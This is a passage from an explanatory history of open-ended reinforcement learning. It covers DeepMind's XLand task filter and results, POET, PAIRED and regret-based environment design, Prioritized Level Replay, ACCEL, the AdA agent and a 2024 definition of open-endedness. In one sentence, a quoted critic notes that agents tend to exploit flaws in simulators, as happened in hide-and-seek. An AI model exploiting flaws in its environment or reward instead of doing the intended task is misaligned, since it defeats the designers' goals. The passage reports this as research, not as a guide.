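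In one recorded game, the agent could score by putting a black pyramid either on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere. It headed for the floor first. After about two and a half seconds the sphere came into view, the agent's estimate for that option jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

### A filter for tasks

Most tasks drawn at random would teach a given agent nothing, because it either fails completely or succeeds without effort. The middle loop, dynamic task generation, therefore tests each candidate task before the agent trains on it. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task passes if it meets three conditions:

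- The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task is not too easy.
- The agent usually does clearly better than the control policy, so the task is not too hard.
- The control policy does badly on average, so random movement is not enough.

Five thresholds define "rarely", "high" and the other vague words. As an illustration, Stooke and colleagues mention settings under which the agent must never score above 450, must beat the control policy by more than 2 points in all ten games, and must face a task on which the control policy averages less than 5. Four invented tasks show the effect of these settings:

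| Candidate task | Control policy's average | Agent's ten scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a cube beside the starting point | 200 | 250 to 400 | Rejected, random movement is enough |
| Find a sphere in plain view | 2 | 300 to 700 | Rejected, too easy |
| Find a sphere behind a wall | 1 | 40 to 300 | Accepted |
| Bring two objects together on an upper floor | 0 | 0 in nine games, 60 in one | Rejected, too hard |

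With a more lenient threshold, the agent might have learned something from its one success on the last task. The best thresholds also change as the agent improves. DeepMind therefore trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and let the thresholds evolve in the same way as the reward tables in Capture the Flag. To decide which of two agents was better, DeepMind used the measure described below.

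Stooke and colleagues cite a precedent for the filter. In 2008, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber evolved the rules of simple games by selecting games in which random players scored badly and trained players scored well. AlphaStar's f_var weighting similarly favoured opponents that a learner beat about half the time. XLand applies the same principle to worlds and goals as well as opponents.

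### Generations

In the outermost loop, a new population replaces the old one. The new agents start with fresh networks and at first learn partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. That agent also joins the pool of co-players, as frozen players did in the AlphaStar league. The pool starts with two policies, one that does nothing and one that acts at random.

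Successive generations can also learn from different rewards. The first two used "self reward-play", which rewards the agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. The remaining three used the ordinary reward. DeepMind introduced self reward-play because ordinary reward can discourage exploration. An agent that cannot see its reward may already be scoring, so it risks losing points by moving anything. Under self reward-play, it has to keep changing things to earn more reward.

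### Why an average would not do

The system must rank agents so that better ones can replace worse ones. An average score over many tasks is a poor measure because tasks with higher possible scores would dominate it. An agent may be able to earn 800 points on one task and only 20 on another. An average can also hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. The score on the worst task is no better, since a single impossible task gives every agent a zero.

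Stooke and colleagues first put all tasks on one scale. For each goal, they divide the agent's score against its hardest co-players by the best such score that any mixture of trained agents achieves. This divisor is the value of a Nash equilibrium among the trained agents. An agent that scores 300 where the divisor is 600 gets a normalised score of 0.5, as does one that scores 10 where the divisor is 20. Each generation of training adds a new agent to the mixture, so the divisor can rise.

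They then sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that the agent falls below on a tenth of the tasks. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 points and strictly better at one or more. Three imaginary agents show the consequences:

| Agent | Average | 10th percentile | 30th percentile | 50th percentile |
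|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on 40% of tasks, zero on the rest | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 on every task | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perfect on 60% of tasks, zero on the rest | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that is perfect on 40 per cent of tasks ranks below the one that scores 0.2 on every task, even though its average is twice as high, because its successes all lie above the 60th percentile, where they don't count. The agent that is perfect on 60 per cent of tasks ranks neither above nor below the one that scores 0.2 on every task, because it scores higher at the 50th percentile but lower at the 10th.

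This ranking favours breadth, and somebody who needed an expert at a few tasks would rank agents differently. In practice DeepMind used a simpler version. It compared agents in the first two generations by participation, the share of tasks on which an agent scores at least one point, and agents in later generations by the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

### Results on held-out tasks

Each agent in the fifth and last generation trained for 200 billion steps, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). It played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. Each attempt lasted 900 steps, so the agent played each task about 65 times on average. Training ran at roughly 50,000 steps a second on eight of Google's AI chips. At that rate, 200 billion steps take about 46 days.

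The test set contained 1,678 pairings of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players, or 11,746 tasks in all. The researchers kept these worlds and games out of training.

| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

Scores can exceed 100 per cent because they are measured against a mixture of DeepMind's earlier agents, not perfect or human play. Some of the improvement came from changing the reward. Generation 2 had trained to reach its goal and then undo it, which is a poor way to collect points, and generation 3 quickly overtook it.

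The agents never scored on the remaining 5 per cent of tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined these and concluded that people could not solve them either. Most required the agent to make a co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and in one a bug had put the object out of reach. Excluding these tasks, participation is 100 per cent. An agent needs only one point out of a possible 900 to count as participating, so the 10th percentile is a better measure of competence.

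The filter produced an unplanned curriculum. From the third generation on, the accepted tasks had stronger co-players, more competition and fewer alternative ways to score, and they required more predicates to change before the agent received any reward.

### Which parts mattered

In a test of early training, the full method reached 84 per cent participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either the task filter or self reward-play made results much worse, and agents learned nothing useful when both were removed.

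For later training, the researchers compared agents by their 10th-percentile score after 20 billion steps, a tenth of the length of the final generation:

- Replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20 per cent.
- Replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one as well lowered it by about another 30 per cent.
- Removing the task filter, with everything else in place, lowered it by about 65 per cent.

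Choosing suitable tasks thus mattered more than the network's design. XLand's size was not enough by itself, because an agent trained on tasks drawn at random from the same space learned far less.

To test the value of generations, the researchers kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth performed better after the same amount of additional training. It had both a fresh network and one more co-player, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped.

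### Hand-made tasks

The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and King of the Hill. Many of these were unlikely to come up in training, or could not come up at all. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900, which is at least 65 per cent of the best possible score.

In XLand's one-against-one Capture the Flag, each player has a coloured cube as its flag and scores while both cubes are on its own floor. The XLand agent had never played the game, unlike DeepMind's 2018 agents, which had trained only on Capture the Flag. The best generation 4 agent could reach the rival's cube but often got lost on the way home or was tagged. Its generation 5 successor usually brought the cube back.

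Other tasks show a similar improvement. One required the agent to keep a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The generation 4 agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, scoring while it fell. The generation 5 agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked its way down, often by trapping it against a wall with its body.

In a task with a purple pyramid on an upper floor and no ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge. It then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task, it had to put a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, found the right arrangement and stopped. The agent does not observe its reward, so it had to recognise from the image that it had succeeded. Stooke and colleagues call this behaviour experimentation, and suggest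 that the agent resorts to it when it has no better plan.

Some tasks defeated the agent:

- It had to cross a chasm by building a ramp. It fell in and could not get out. The training worlds contained no places from which a player could not escape.
- It had to build several ramps, one for each floor.
- It had to lead a co-player that was following it onto a certain floor. It never tried out how the co-player would react.

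Every training world had a ramp to any floor the agent had to reach, so the slab task was as unfamiliar as the chasm task. The difference may be that the agent could use trial and error with the slab, since it could try again after a bad throw, whereas a fall into the chasm ended the attempt.

### Hide-and-seek without practice

The researchers also saved 13 versions of the final agent during its training and matched every version against every other at hide-and-seek, on 1,000 worlds per pairing. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking, with little sign of forgetting. Progress alternated between the two roles, with only the hiders improving for a while, then only the seekers, and so on.

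In OpenAI's experiment, such exchanges arose because hiders and seekers trained against each other. The XLand versions had never trained against each other, and hide-and-seek was not among their training games. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agents learned the skills in other tasks. But some of those tasks closely resembled hide-and-seek. An agent might have to see the other player while that player pursued an unrelated goal, so it had already practised the seeker's role.

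The same versions also played a form of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself and dominated its earliest versions more. Chicken is a simple example of the social dilemmas that OpenAI's game had left out, though the agents had no rules or institutions for resolving them.

### Fine-tuning

The researchers then trained the finished agent further on individual hand-made tasks, for 100 million steps (about 30 minutes) per task. They compared the result with the agent before this extra training and with new agents trained from scratch on the same task for as long.

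| Agent | Average share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| From scratch, 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no extra training | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million extra steps | 77% |

Most agents that started from scratch never scored. The XLand agent learned to lead the co-player onto the right floor, at least in an easy version of that task. Without extra training, it averaged 39 per cent on the tasks in this test, well below its 65 per cent average on all 42 tasks, so these tasks were harder for it than most. Stooke and colleagues reported an average improvement of 340 per cent from fine-tuning. The averages in the table only double, so the larger figure presumably reflects tasks on which the agent scored close to zero before fine-tuning.

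The comparison shows that skills learned in XLand transfer to new XLand tasks, whereas OpenAI had found only modest transfer with its hide-and-seek agents. It does not show that less training is needed in total, because the XLand agent had already trained for 2,000 times as many steps in its final generation alone.

### How general is "generally capable"?

The paper's title describes the agents as generally capable without qualification. DeepMind's announcement describes them more cautiously as "starting to be generally capable within this task space". The held-out tasks were new combinations of familiar parts, with the same physics, controls, twelve kinds of object and four relations in their goals. A good test score therefore shows that the agent can recombine what it has learned, but gives little evidence of how it would cope with a liquid, a door with a key or a goal such as "visit every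 room once", which depends on past events as well as the current state.

Opinions in 2021 differed on how much the result mattered. In *What I Read*, afairless (2021) quotes the forum writer 1a3orn, who called it "an entirely unprecedented level of generality" for an agent trained with reinforcement learning. Daniel Kokotajlo shared the laboratory's announcement in *DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and readers debated it in the comments.

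One commenter there raised three objections. The laws of physics never changed, so the agent was general only across geometry and the wording of goals. The goal language could express only "and", "or" and "not". The agent also often seemed to try things at random until something worked, which is less impressive than planning, since recognising success is the easier part.

Kokotajlo replied that humans had also evolved under a single set of physical laws. He expected that larger agents with longer training would handle a richer goal language, and offered to bet on it. The commenter answered that the achievement was doing new tasks without huge amounts of practice, and that the physics had been part of every training game. People have to learn a lot about the physical world within their lifetimes, as a blacksmith learns how metals behave.

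The objection about physics limits the claim more than the reply suggests. Evolution also took place under one set of physical laws, but those laws govern fire, metal and water, while XLand's govern solid blocks that players can push, lift and freeze. The result is still not trivial. Agents that master one game usually fail when its goal changes, but this agent could switch to a new goal mid-game with almost no loss in performance.

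A former researcher in the field doubted that the method could extend to the real world at a reasonable cost. Somebody would have to build far more realistic worlds, and agents tend to exploit any flaw in a simulator, as they had in hide-and-seek. XLand shifts the problem problem in this sense. Its designers no longer had to make each task, but they had to make the generator, and the agent could only meet what the generator was able to produce. (DeepMind later built a richer one, XLand 2.0, for an agent called AdA.)

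Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, later commented on SIMA 2, a newer DeepMind agent that acts in several 3D virtual worlds. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he called it an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded. He did not mention XLand. XLand's games all share one set of controls and one style of graphics, so an agent can succeed in them and still fail across games designed by different companies.

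## Automatic choice of training environments and the AdA agent, 2019–2023

XLand could generate far more tasks than any agent could play, and its agents learned well only because a filter chose suitable tasks. Other researchers had worked on how to choose training tasks since 2019, mostly outside DeepMind and in simpler worlds such as obstacle courses and small mazes. Three of them, Michael Dennis, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, later joined DeepMind and helped write its 2024 paper on open-endedness. DeepMind combined these researchers' methods with its own generated worlds to train AdA, a 2023 agent that can work out the hidden rules of a new task within minutes.

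### POET and its evolving terrains

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argued that an open-ended process would have to change the environment as well as the opponents, since no amount of competition at Go will teach an agent to write poetry. Their system, built at Uber's AI laboratory, trains simulated two-legged walkers on 2D obstacle courses. A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the attempt. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of the ground.

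POET starts with one walker on flat ground and keeps repeating three operations:

- It creates new terrains by slightly changing existing ones on which the walker scores at least 200. It discards a new terrain if the walker scores below 50 or above 300 there, and prefers terrains unlike earlier ones. At most 20 terrains are active, and the oldest make way for new ones.
- It trains each walker on its own terrain.
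- It tests walkers on one another's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET then created a terrain with small stumps and trained a copy of this walker there. The copy kept stumbling at first, but after several hundred rounds it had learned to stand up and jump. POET transferred it back to the flat terrain, where it outperformed the kneeling walker and, with more practice, reached a score of 349. The kneeling walker, stuck in a local optimum that training on flat ground could not get it out of, reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

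Such transfers were common. In each of three runs, POET ran about 19,000 tests, each with a group of visitors on one terrain, and a visitor won about half of them.

The researchers then tested whether a walker could learn POET's hardest terrains directly. A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. New walkers trained from scratch on three terrains, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, never scored more than 40. They learned to stop in front of the obstacles because standing still loses fewer points than falling.

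A gradual curriculum did better. The researchers started new walkers on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards one of POET's terrains, giving them as much training as POET had needed. The walkers often reached the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones.

These comparisons favour POET, because the researchers chose the targets from terrains that POET had already solved. Researchers cannot direct POET towards a terrain chosen in advance. A fairer test compares POET with a version that has no transfers. That version solved none of the terrains in the hardest category, whereas the full system solved some in all three runs.

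POET could still generate only a limited range of problems because every obstacle had a maximum size. Its cut-offs of 50 and 300 points suited only this walker. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced agents specialised for particular terrains. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which introduces a successor, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

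### Regret

A general method needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on one game's scoring. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the agent's own score:

Regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π).

Here θ is an environment, π is the agent's policy, π* is the best policy for θ, and U_θ is a policy's score in θ.

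They also named the wider problem unsupervised environment design (UED). A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses settings that suit the agent's current ability. The simplest approach, domain randomisation, picks settings at random, so it rarely produces anything like a real maze. Another approach trains an adversary to choose settings that minimise the agent's score.

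Suppose the adversary can choose among three mazes, and a reference agent stands in for the best policy:

| Maze | Reference agent's score | Learner's score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal behind several turns | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's score picks the walled-in goal, from which nobody can learn anything. One that maximises regret picks the maze with several turns, since the reference agent has shown that a better score is possible. (Researchers later also studied regret as a safeguard against agents that learn the wrong goal.)

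### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best policy for every maze in advance, so Dennis and colleagues trained the reference agent alongside the learner. Their method, PAIRED, also trains a third network, the adversary, which builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then one obstacle at a time. The learner and the reference agent each play the maze several times, and PAIRED estimates regret as the reference agent's best score minus the learner's average. The adversary and the reference agent receive this difference as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

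If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary also has a reason to start with easy problems. Suppose the learner scores 0 on both a short maze and a long one, while the reference agent scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one. The adversary gets more reward from the short maze, where the regret is 0.9 rather than 0.6. Once the learner can solve that maze, the regret shrinks and the adversary has to build a harder one.

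As in XLand, the worst score cannot rank policies if one possible task is unsolvable. Minimax regret, a rule from decision theory, instead chooses the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Suppose some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. Minimax regret then chooses such a policy, because failing in a solvable maze gives a regret of at least the whole gap, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a smaller regret.

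Because the adversary and the reference agent share a reward, Dennis and colleagues treated them as one player in a zero-sum game against the learner. They proved that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the pair plays its joint best response, the learner follows a minimax regret policy. The proof does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium. Before equilibrium, a solvable maze that both agents fail has an estimated regret of 0, the same as an impossible maze.

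In tests, the agents faced mazes designed by people, which they had never seen:

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that minimises the score | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED did best by a wide margin, although it still failed most attempts. In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, the version that minimised the robot's reward made hopping impossible, and the reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

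### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it places many blocks and gets feedback on the maze only at the end. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoided this problem with a method, PLR, that draws random levels (the paper's term for individual environments) and records which ones are worth playing again.

Prioritized Level Replay scores a level by the agent's prediction errors. While the agent plays, part of its network predicts the reward still to come. If the agent always fails a level or always solves it, the network learns to predict the reward correctly, as 0 or 1. If the agent solves the level half the time, the network may predict 0.5, but the reward is either 0 or 1, so the prediction is always off. Large errors should therefore mark the levels from which the agent can still learn.

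PLR sorts the levels by the size of these errors and gives each a weight based on its rank. In the simplest setting, three levels have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so it replays them 55, 27 and 18 per cent of the time. Old scores become unreliable as the agent improves, so PLR also favours levels it has not played for a long time:

P = (1 − ρ) P_score + ρ P_stale,

where P_score comes from the ranking, P_stale is proportional to the time since a level was last played, and ρ sets the balance between them. The method improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games of Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels.

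*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) connected PLR to regret. It showed that selecting among random levels is a form of UED, and that a small change gives PLR a robustness guarantee at equilibrium. In the changed version, the agent learns only from replayed levels, which the method has selected. It still plays new random levels so that the method can score them, but discards that experience.

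Random generation will hardly ever produce a long winding maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore brought back POET's idea of changing existing environments. Its method, ACCEL, starts with empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high. ACCEL assumes that a small change to a level usually changes its regret only a little.

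ACCEL does not need POET's score limits or population of walkers, because it selects levels by regret and trains a single agent on all of them. In the maze tests, its typical success rate was close to 100 per cent, while PLR's was below 80 per cent. On the walker's obstacle courses, it produced terrains about as complex as POET's using less than 0.05 per cent of the experience and a single graphics card.

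### Do the estimates measure regret?

All these methods estimate regret, because calculating it exactly requires knowing the best policy for every level. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates with a simulated robot that has to find its way to a goal. One estimate uses the agent's prediction errors, counting only cases where it did better than predicted. The other subtracts the agent's current prediction from its best score so far on a level.

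The researchers collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compared each level's success rate with two estimates of its regret. The estimate based on the best past score rose slightly with the success rate, although regret should fall as an agent improves. The estimate based on prediction errors was so noisy that it gave many mastered levels a high priority. The agents therefore spent much of their training on levels they could already solve.

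Rutherford and colleagues scored each level by its learning potential, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The measure came from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and others. It multiplies the chance of a success to learn from, p, by the room for improvement, 1 − p. AlphaStar used the same function, called f_var, to choose opponents in 2019, with p as the win rate against an opponent.

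| Level | Success rate p | True regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A simplified calculation shows why prediction errors looked promising. If an agent succeeds on a level with probability p and predicts exactly p, it is off by 1 − p when it succeeds and by p when it fails. The average error is then p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p), which ranks levels in the same order as learning potential. The problem seems to be poor predictions. The robot sees little of its surroundings, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that it often cannot tell how well it is doing.

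Their own method runs the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and trains on a mix of these and random levels. It outperformed PLR in all four test settings, including a simplified version of XLand, and outperformed ACCEL wherever they compared the two. To check robustness, they ran each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at its results on the ones where it did worst. In the setting with a single robot, the methods had nearly the same average over all levels, but the new method was clearly better on the hardest ones.

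Regret worked as a score when the researchers could estimate it closely. In the single-robot tests, they tried a score of 1 − p, which is close to true regret if every level is solvable. It did about as well as p(1 − p) when they used only solvable levels, but did badly when they included unsolvable ones, because it favoured those.

They also cite a 2024 finding that training can stall even when levels are chosen by true regret. Suppose a goal lies behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for that level goes straight to the correct door, but an agent that cannot see the goal has to guess. Its regret stays high however long it trains, so a method that maximises regret may keep choosing such levels.

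In this form, learning potential applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and measuring it takes many extra games. If random generation hardly ever produces a valid level, there may be no useful levels to select. Prediction errors also remain in use, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) calls them a simple yet effective way to score levels for PLR.

### AdA and XLand 2.0

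Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) applied automatic task selection on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. DeepMind's earlier XLand agent had to manage a new task on its first attempt, without learning from its mistakes. Their agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), gets several attempts and is meant to improve from one to the next.

This required tasks that an agent cannot solve by skill alone. One objection to the original XLand was that its physics never changed. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which replace objects with others when a condition is met. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn into a purple pyramid. The rules differ from task to task, and the game can hide all or part of them.

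To create a training task, the program first picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order. It adds irrelevant objects and rules that lead to dead ends, so an agent that tries everything may destroy something it needs.

XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, a figure the researchers calculated by assuming fairly strict limits on objects and rules. Some accounts instead give 25 billion, which is the number of tasks DeepMind drew from this space in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

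### Learning without changing the network

AdA plays each task in an episode of one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory until the episode ends. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA observes the reward it has just received, so it can tell whether an experiment worked.

During training, reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights. Each episode repeats one task, so the network earns more reward if it makes good use of earlier trials. It thus learns how to learn, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. After training, the weights stay fixed and AdA adapts only through its memory. This memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can use information from many earlier moments. An ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a running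 summary, failed to adapt.

In one test task, Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from a certain pair of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs. In its first trials, AdA tries out combinations and sometimes triggers the second rule, which leaves it unable to make the cube. Once it has found the right pair, it fetches those objects more directly in later trials. By the eighth trial, it scores almost as well as a version with extra training on the test tasks.

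### The curriculum and the teacher

The researchers compared two ways of choosing tasks. One extended XLand's filter and replaced its random control policy with one that does nothing. The other was the 2021 version of PLR, which trains only on replayed levels. It kept an archive of 1,000 tasks, and AdA trained on a task from the archive one time in five. Otherwise, AdA tried a new task without training on it, and the task joined the archive if its score was higher than the lowest one there.

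AdA's developers adapted PLR to repeated trials by counting only the prediction errors in the last trial. Errors in early trials are normal because AdA is still finding out how the task works, but large errors in the last trial suggest that AdA has not learned to solve the task.

Both methods did far better than choosing tasks at random, and PLR did better than the filter, especially when agents had many trials. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, with more rules to discover, although neither method used complexity as a criterion. PLR was useful here despite the flaws that Rutherford and colleagues later found in regret estimates. The comparison did not include p(1 − p).

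For its first 4 billion training steps, AdA also learned from a smaller agent that had already trained for 25 billion steps. This technique, called distillation, had also linked the generations of XLand agents. It was essential for large networks. In one test, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when trained from scratch, but clearly outperformed it after learning from a teacher. Distillation also helped when the teacher and student were the same size and their combined experience was no greater than that of an agent trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that a new network can avoid bad behaviours its teacher learned early in training.

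The main version of AdA had 353 million parameters, of which 169 million were in the Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps. This took one week for the teacher and four for AdA, on 64 of Google's AI chips. AdA was still improving when training stopped. (DeepMind's 2024 paper would describe it as open-ended for about a month.)

### Comparison with human players

AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks drawn from the same distribution as its training tasks. It kept improving for up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. A version trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, could keep adapting for over half an hour.

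The researchers also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people remember what they learned in earlier episodes, each player attempted a task in only one episode, which had one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both the human players and AdA improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The rate of improvement is better evidence than the scores themselves, because the players reported lag that may have held them back, and because the scores were scaled by the best rewards of an AdA agent with extra training. The researchers therefore rescaled each side's results by its own maximum and still found similar improvement.

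People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever arose in AdA's training. People failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because those tasks required complicated movements.

"Human timescale" refers only to adaptation after training. AdA makes 7.5 decisions a second, so if each training step is one decision, 100 billion steps amount to more than 400 years of play. People needed only 23 practice tasks to learn XLand, though they also had a lifetime of other experience.

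### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers then varied the size of the network, its memory and the supply of tasks.

| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Higher scores, especially with many trials |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially with many trials |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, especially for the larger of two networks |
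| Complexity of the worlds | Simple or complex worlds | Larger networks helped less in simple worlds |

Larger networks, longer memories and more tasks all helped AdA most at the 20th percentile of task scores, so they made it more dependable across tasks as well as better at those it could already do.

Performance rose roughly in a straight line with network size on logarithmic scales, as it does for language models. Bauer and colleagues compare this to a power law, but their largest Transformer was only 44 times the size of the smallest, a short range for establishing such a law. The largest network was not always the best choice for a given amount of computation. A comparison of two task pool sizes showed that more tasks helped, but not how quickly the benefit would shrink as the pool grew.

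Simple worlds limited what a larger network could learn, so the researchers suggest that settings with no upper limit on complexity may matter most for making agents more adaptable. They give the example of a world with several agents, which was also the starting point of the 2019 manifesto. The main AdA agent, however, trained alone, and its challenges came from the choice of tasks.

A separate version of AdA spent half its training on two-player tasks, with past copies of itself as partners. More trials improved its scores on almost 90 per cent of new tasks. Two copies of this agent learned during an episode to divide the work, for instance by passing objects over a wall. They did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random. Both players always had the same goal, so the experiment included neither competition nor the conflicts within groups that the manifesto had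 also predicted would drive learning.

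## The 2024 argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

The POET, XLand and AdA papers all used the word "open-ended", but they shared no test for it. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) complained in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that many machine learning papers had "open-ended learning" in their titles but very few tried to define it. In 2024, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a formal definition and argued that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

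*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that any AI able to outperform people across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. It also argues that only a few steps may remain before such systems can be built on large language models and similar models. It is a position paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, and reports no new experiments.

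### Novelty and learnability

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact can be anything that comes out of the system, such as an aircraft design, a scientific paper or a policy saved during training. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over whatever chance is involved. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

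- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning now, there would always be an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Learnability in this sense is a property of a whole sequence, unlike the learning potential p(1 − p) of a single task. Some invented losses show both conditions at work:

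| Artifacts seen | Loss on the 5th | Loss on the 6th | Loss on the 7th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty means that the losses rise along each row. They need not rise at every step, as long as an artifact with a higher loss always comes eventually. Learnability means that the losses decrease down each column.

Hughes and colleagues wanted to formalize a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros that open-ended systems surprise us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Their example is a student who reads another laboratory's papers. If the student knew only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations would be hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising.

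A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and then has nothing new to discover. Strictly, the condition fails from the start, because the frames are independent and a distant frame is no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch may bring something new, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

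Whether the artifacts are interesting depends on the loss, which the observer chooses, and is not a separate condition in the definition. If the student cares about a paper's method and not its font, the loss would count only errors about the method. The observer has to fix the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the artifacts, invent a sequence that meets the definition, and call the system open-ended.

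### Verdicts on existing systems

Hughes and colleagues classify three of the systems from earlier research as open-ended for human observers.

| System | Artifacts | Novel because | Learnable because |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Policies saved during training | It wins with moves that professionals would rarely play | People who study its play do better against it |
| AdA | Agents saved during training | They master more and more unfamiliar tasks | The choice of training tasks builds up skills in an order people can follow |
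| POET | Pairs of a terrain and a walker | Mutations create unpredictable terrains | Each mutation is small, so a terrain resembles its ancestors |

All three are narrow. AlphaGo cannot discover anything outside Go, and POET will stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

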